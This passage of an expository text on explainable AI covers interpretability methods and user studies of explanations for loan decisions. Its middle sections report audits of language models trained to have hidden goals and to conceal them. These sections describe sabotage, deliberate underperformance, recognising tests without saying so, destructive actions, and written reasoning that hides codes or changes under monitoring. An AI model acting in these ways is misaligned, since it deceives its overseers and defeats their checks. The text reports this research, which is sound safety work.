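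Each swap answers a counterfactual question about the system's workings rather than about a person. Suppose the bank's network follows Rule C, and its engineers suspect that certain neurons carry the effect of region. They copy those neurons' activations from a run on someone in South into a run on someone in North who earns £50,000. If they are right, the approval becomes a refusal, although her record still lists North. Changing her address to South would also have led to a refusal, but it would have shown only that region matters, not where in the network it has its effect. Knowing where would not help her, but it could help an engineer who wanted to remove the effect.

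### When does a network follow an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is the formal standard behind these tests. Let $C$ be the simple algorithm, $S$ one of its intermediate results, $N$ the network and $L$ the location that supposedly holds $S$. Write $C^{S\leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the algorithm's output on input $a$ when $S$ takes the value it would have had on input $a'$, and use the same notation for the network. The test is whether

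$$C^{S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a)\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } a'.$$

If this holds for every intermediate result, alone and in combination, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Every change to the algorithm's steps then corresponds to a change in the network with the same effect, and one can ignore the rest of the network's detail.

The two programs for self-employed applicants fail this test even on positive numbers. If we take the first two terms of the network's formula from a run on £50,000 and £30,000 and put them into a run on £10,000 and £40,000, the network returns £35,000. If we do the same with the first program, carrying over the result from the first run that the first figure is larger, it returns £10,000. An assessor could therefore learn that the two programs work differently without thinking to try a loss.

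Large networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the equation holds, which Geiger and colleagues call interchange intervention accuracy. If $a$ and $a'$ are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the measure is how often the algorithm and the network give the same output, which is the fidelity of a surrogate. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on large language models can in practice aim only for approximate abstraction.

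Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences combined "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways, and a logical algorithm supplied the correct answers. One network, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time and partly reproduced the algorithm's structure. The other was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

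### Finding features that nobody has named

Swapping activations tests a hypothesis, but somebody has to come up with the hypothesis first. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding candidates. Engineers record a network's activations $x$ at one layer while it processes a large amount of text. They then train a second network to turn each $x$ into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild an approximation $\hat x$ from that list. Training minimises

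$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\times(\text{a penalty for active features}).$$

Without the penalty, the second network could use thousands of features at once, and none would need to mean anything. The penalty tends to make each feature respond to one kind of content. People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

To see how features combine, Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a related tool called a transcoder. It rebuilds what a layer's neurons put out from what they took in, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The result for one prompt is an attribution graph, which they build as follows:

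1. They replace the network's neurons with transcoder features, which gives a replacement model.
2. They run the original on the prompt and add corrections wherever the replacement model differs from it. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. On this prompt, the two models now give identical outputs.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.
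4. They remove features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting account by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

The replacement model is a surrogate and has a surrogate's weaknesses. For a test network with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50% of cases in a sample that excluded the easiest ones. The corrections in the second step make the outputs match for one prompt, but nobody can interpret those corrections. Ameisen and colleagues warn that two models with identical outputs on a prompt may still use different mechanisms, which is why the last step matters.

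### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. They prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and recorded which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

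This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but not a full account of the answer. The graph also contained connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The method copies the attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes.

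One of these examples is closer to the decisions that people want explained. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model what other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder that the model had also represented. The graph showed the diagnosis that connected her symptoms to the model's suggestion, which a counterfactual about her blood pressure would have left out. In another case, a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was actually comparing two diagnoses.

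### An audit for a planted goal

In these examples, the researchers chose the question, but an auditor may not know what to ask. In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied this problem by training a language model to have a hidden goal and asking teams of researchers to find it.

The goal was to please reward models, the automated graders whose scores steer a language model's training. The model learned from invented documents that these graders had odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. Further training rewarded it for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to satisfy preferences it hadn't been trained to satisfy, such as one for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

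Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the goal worked, this time knowing what they were looking for. One feature, which represented the graders' preferences, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. They found that the planted goal contributed little to the chocolate suggestions. Training had also created a separate tendency to suggest chocolate for any recipe, which didn't depend on those features.

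Three teams out of four is a small sample, and nobody can repeat the exercise with researchers who already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same problem to AI agents, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it had fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

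### Do internal tools beat good questions?

None of these results shows how much looking inside contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench benchmark to measure this. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

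| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Looks inside? | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many simulated messages from users | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that look inside a model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

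The internal tools sometimes helped. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts without them and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but it succeeded in 15 with two of the methods that only generate text. In another case, the autoencoder identified the right subject, programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the model's habit of cheating on tests of its code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might have used the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

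*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result for sparse autoencoders. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two language models, including promotion of an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and looked for features that a reference group of models lacked. The features they found identified the objectives directly, and suppressing them cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. However, the method ranked features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't. An auditor who didn't know the objective would first have to find such prompts.

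### Checks before a model's release

Anthropic nevertheless uses internal evidence when it decides whether to release a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in 2026 as its most capable model to date, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, researchers also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so. They then suppressed those signs to see whether it behaved differently. Asking the model couldn't settle this, because a model that behaves well only when tested might also deny having noticed a test.

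These checks supplement behavioural tests. Anthropic's later safety report, *Claude Fable 5*, cites interpretability analyses alongside its finding that a related model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit as a whole. A person working with an automated agent examined five models and correctly identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. But those three had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would catch a model that does.

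### Doubts about a complete account

Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers depend on an overwhelmingly large number of connections, and they think their method would very likely miss a calculation important for safety. They would count an audit that found nothing as only modest evidence that the model was safe. A positive finding is much stronger evidence. When researchers replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento", they showed that the step exists, whatever the model's other connections do.

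Some behaviour may not follow any short algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues cite a proposal that language models do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb, each of which makes certain answers more likely when the numbers fit a certain pattern. A correct description of such a model might be too long to be useful.

The tools can also produce a tidy but wrong account. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested the type of transcoder behind these attribution graphs on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but represented a multi-step calculation as a sum of single-step ones. The penalty that limits the number of active features can encourage this, because the single-step version may need fewer of them than the real calculation. In real language models, two types of transcoder sometimes suggested sharply different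 circuits for the same behaviour. Outside researchers can at least look for such conflicts, since Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as its rationale?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This text is itself an output, and the answer may have come from other calculations. A bank that used such a model to assess loans could therefore send the applicant text that looks like the reasons her counterfactual left out but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

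Lindsey and colleagues traced an example of this. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, which it could not do. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5, and suppressing the features for either number moved its answer away from 0.8. On an easier problem, the model wrote that the square root of 0.64 was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had computed the root.

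*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can misrepresent its calculation, and no single test detects all three. First, the model may have settled on an answer before producing reasons for it. To detect this, researchers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions the hint. Second, the model may need to write something in order to calculate, even though the words don't reflect the calculation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove parts of the text and check whether the answers get worse. Third, the exact wording may carry a hidden code, in which case a paraphrase with the same meaning should make the answers worse.

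Measured faithfulness varies widely between tests and models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 study in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models. It also cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making them less accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes an earlier finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer.

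Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question, which is whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers. Their observers were five other language models. Each saw a model's answer about one record, such as a patient's, and predicted its answer about a similar record that differed in at most two features. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

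$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The score uses Günther and colleagues' idea of an informative explanation, but measures the average gain instead of what the explanation rules out for certain.

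Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. This counterfactual showed that the stated principle didn't explain the model's choices, but it didn't show what did.

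*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests can be unreliable because a language model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. An inconsistency in a single pair of answers could be due to chance, but chance wouldn't explain why explanations improved predictions for all 18 models.

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes when it knows someone is monitoring it. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still readable and informative. None of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic publishes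 a full set of tests for the three kinds of misrepresentation.

A bank should therefore treat a written reason as a hypothesis to check. If its language model refuses our applicant and writes that her debts were too high, the bank can remove the debts from her record, leave everything else unchanged and run the model several times. If the model keeps refusing her, the stated reason is at best incomplete. If it approves her instead, that would show that the debts affected the decision, but not that it was right to count them against her.

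## Do people understand a system better with these explanations?

A bank can check an explanation by rerunning its model, but finding out whether customers understand it requires testing it on people. Wachter and colleagues expected lay people to understand counterfactuals but struggle with a system's internal logic. For years, few researchers tested either expectation. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

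### Ways to measure understanding

The most direct test is whether someone can predict what the system will do in a new case. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions. In forward simulation, people study some of a model's decisions and then predict its decisions about other cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case and the model's decision, then predict the model's decision after someone edits the case. Our applicant faces a question like this when she wonders about the job at £55,000.

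A researcher can also ask people about the whole system. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a trial of a conversational guide to explanations. Participants answer whether a certain feature is the most important one for all applicants. They can't use the guide while they answer, so they have to rely on what they learned from it.

Other tests measure whether people notice the system's mistakes and whether they make better decisions with its help. Someone who copies an accurate system's answers will usually decide well but also repeat its mistakes.

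The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand. The answers are unreliable because people tend to overrate their grasp of complicated things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it with devices such as crossbows and natural events such as tides. People rated their own knowledge lower after they had to explain how these things worked. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several likely causes. One is that people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. An applicant who learns that her income mattered could easily make this mistake about the bank's rule.

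### Two numbers help, but eight don't

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether lay people can use a model's actual logic. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but its rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test were the same either way.

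People guessed each prediction before they saw it, and their error was the absolute difference between the guess and the prediction. The most accurate group saw a model with two visible weights, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The published test statistics imply that this group's average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, which is a large effect. People who saw eight weights did worse than every other group, including people who saw none.

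Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that lay readers can't follow too much detail, but these readers could use a model's logic when it was short. The result suggests that our applicant could follow Rule C, which has only two cut-offs and a region, although the experiment didn't test rules of that kind.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people notice its mistakes. One apartment at the end of the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because of the weight it gave to bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again when 750 other people took the same test with prices typical of the whole country.

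The problem seems fairly easy to fix. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

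The researchers had used those same weights to design the test. They saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with too many. Seeing the weights helped people looking for faults in the model, although it hindered those trying to price an apartment.

### How much do counterfactuals help?

Warren and colleagues tested explanations of an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to a person's weight, sex, drinks, drinking time and whether they have eaten. The 127 participants predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. They then predicted 40 more without feedback.

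During the first 40 cases, one group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The third group saw only the result.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
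| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about two more answers right in every 40 than the group without explanations. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ reliably from that of either other group. But people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. They also trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would greatly overestimate how much more people learn from counterfactuals than from causal explanations.

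This comparison doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than an explanation of the whole system, because the causal explanations were about one person at a time and nobody saw the formula. Warren and colleagues also found that, in the second half of the test, participants became better at judging the effects of yes-or-no facts (sex and a full stomach) but not of numbers (weight, drinks and time). This happened with every type of explanation, so it may be hard to learn from individual letters how a bank treats a number such as income.

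Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in a smaller study of 32 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a model's answers, saw explanations, and predicted again. One model judged whether people earned more than $50,000 and the other whether film reviews were positive. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the models, so that students couldn't do well by guessing the truth. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

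| Explanation | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| An if-then rule for similar cases | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| The most similar known example | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Steps leading to a counterfactual | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| All four together | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Only LIME on the income records clearly helped. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, similar examples also helped with counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points. Even if no explanation worked, about one of these 20 comparisons should look significant by chance, so two successes are weak evidence. The margins of error are also wide enough that the counterfactuals could have a useful benefit that the tests did not detect.

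The students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly after seeing it. They rated the combination of all four explanations among the best, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

### Ranges instead of points

Understanding improved most clearly when explanations gave ranges of values instead of single values. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, asked 252 adults to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan. Half saw ordinary counterfactuals, which gave specific values, such as an income of $854. The others saw a range for each feature, such as an income from $412 to $1,013, with a guarantee that the model would approve any application within all the ranges.

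Participants then answered 12 questions. They had to choose the change most likely to get an application approved, predict decisions about new applications, and say which feature of an approved application could cause a refusal if it changed slightly. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. This is a very large effect (partial $\eta^2=0.47$, where 0.14 counts as large by a common rule of thumb). Whether the explanations came as tables, sentences or pictures made no clear difference to understanding.

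Part of the advantage was inevitable because several questions required information that a single point doesn't contain. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 said they relied on distance, assuming that an application close to the point would probably succeed. A counterfactual doesn't guarantee this, as Rule B shows. Participants could also look at the explanation while they answered, so the study shows that lay people can read and apply a range, but not that they learned how the bank decides. Their comments showed that they also wanted justifications, which neither kind of explanation gave.

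In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran a trial that tested what people remembered. They had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI system's help. Participants saw either no explanation, scores for how much each feature mattered, point counterfactuals or ranges. While the AI's price and the explanation were visible, people with ranges made better estimates than people without explanations. Point counterfactuals also seemed to help, but the difference could have been chance ($p=0.079$).

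In the next part of the trial, people predicted the AI's price without seeing it or any explanation, and the four groups did about equally well. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between ranges and the other two kinds of explanation, though they call ranges superior. People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so they may have improved their estimates by staying closer to its price, without understanding the AI any better.

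Günther and colleagues cite the study by VanNostrand and colleagues to support their own explanation cards, which also give ranges. The two trials suggest that a customer would find such a card useful while she has it in front of her, so she may need to keep it if she plans to change jobs next year.

### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues tested whether people can work out how a model behaves in general from explanations of single decisions. Participants played private lenders who used a model's predictions of which borrowers would default. A table showed them 16 loan requests at a time and coloured each fact by its SHAP value. Participants could load more requests. They could also invent a request and see the model's prediction, much like the what-if access that Huang and Grote want for people who contest decisions.

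The researchers ran the study with 40 people under supervision and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight decisions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

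On the eight prediction questions, the supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. The online group's confidence ratings hardly changed until people saw their scores, and ended up lower than before they had seen any explanation. This shows that people may feel fairly sure of a model they can barely predict, even when they are free to experiment with it. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's answers.

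Misplaced confidence can also make people accept bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues of more than 1,500 people. Explanations made them more likely to accept a model's recommendation, even when it was wrong. This is a serious risk for people who review refusals.

### Explanations in conversation

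A customer who doesn't understand a letter would normally ask someone about it. The same survey reports that non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to discuss them in ordinary language. A language model could answer their questions at any hour, and much more cheaply than a bank's staff.

So far, there is little sign that conversational explanations improve understanding. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants scored only 47–50% on questions about how a model worked and 32–34% on finding its weaknesses. The paper leaves open whether conversation helps, particularly compared with other well-designed explanations. Its planned full study will separate the effects of conversation, a fixed list of questions and answers, and feedback.

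Explaining a system through a chatbot also means checking the chatbot. If our applicant asks it whether £55,000 would be safe, it could give her a fluent answer that is true of Rule A when the bank uses Rule B. The chatbot should therefore run the bank's model or consult a verified description of it before answering. It could then also tell her when an explanation doesn't support an answer to her question.

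### Customers, case workers, auditors and developers

Most of these experiments tested lay people, but other people read explanations too. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue that an explanation has to suit its readers' purpose and background knowledge. For example, someone who only wants light needs to know that flipping a switch turns on the bulb, but someone who works on other circuits needs to know that the switch closes a circuit and lets a current heat the filament.

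*Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024) proposes that people affected by a decision mainly need something they can act on. This fits the applicant who wants a loan next year, but people who think a decision is wrong, like Aisha and Kenji, need something they can use as evidence.

Auditors need to compare groups, and the study by Ley and colleagues showed that whether people get this comparison right can depend on the kind of summary they see. Developers need to find faults, but even experts can miss them. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to uncover problems with the data or the model.

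### Can an expert read the explanation for you?

If a full description of a system is too hard for the public, a case worker could read it for the applicant, which answers much of the objection from 2017. People regularly rely on doctors and lawyers to interpret documents they couldn't use themselves, without concluding that the documents should contain less. A case worker can also spend an afternoon on a model with eight features, while the participants in the apartment study had a few minutes and no particular reason to look for faults.

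None of the experiments described here gave an applicant a case worker, so they don't show how well this would work. The data scientists' failures suggest that case workers would need training in what each kind of explanation can't show. The apartment study suggests some simple precautions. A case worker could write down her own judgement of an application before she sees the model's score, and the software could warn her when an applicant is unusual. She would also have to be independent enough to tell the applicant that the bank was wrong, which may be difficult if the bank pays her.

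The applicant still needs some information herself, because she knows things the case worker doesn't. Only Aisha could say that her debts were lower than the bank's record showed, and only Yaojun or his doctor could mention his blood disorder. The bank should show each applicant the data it used, say which facts counted against her, and tell her how to get the decision reviewed. If it gives advice, it should explain the limits of that advice.

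The case worker can summarise the rest in a few sentences, such as "People in North need £45,000 and people in South need £60,000." This is about as simple as the two-feature apartment model. Our applicant could probably use it to predict how the bank would treat her colleague in South. If his letter gave a different figure, she would know that the summary was wrong or incomplete.
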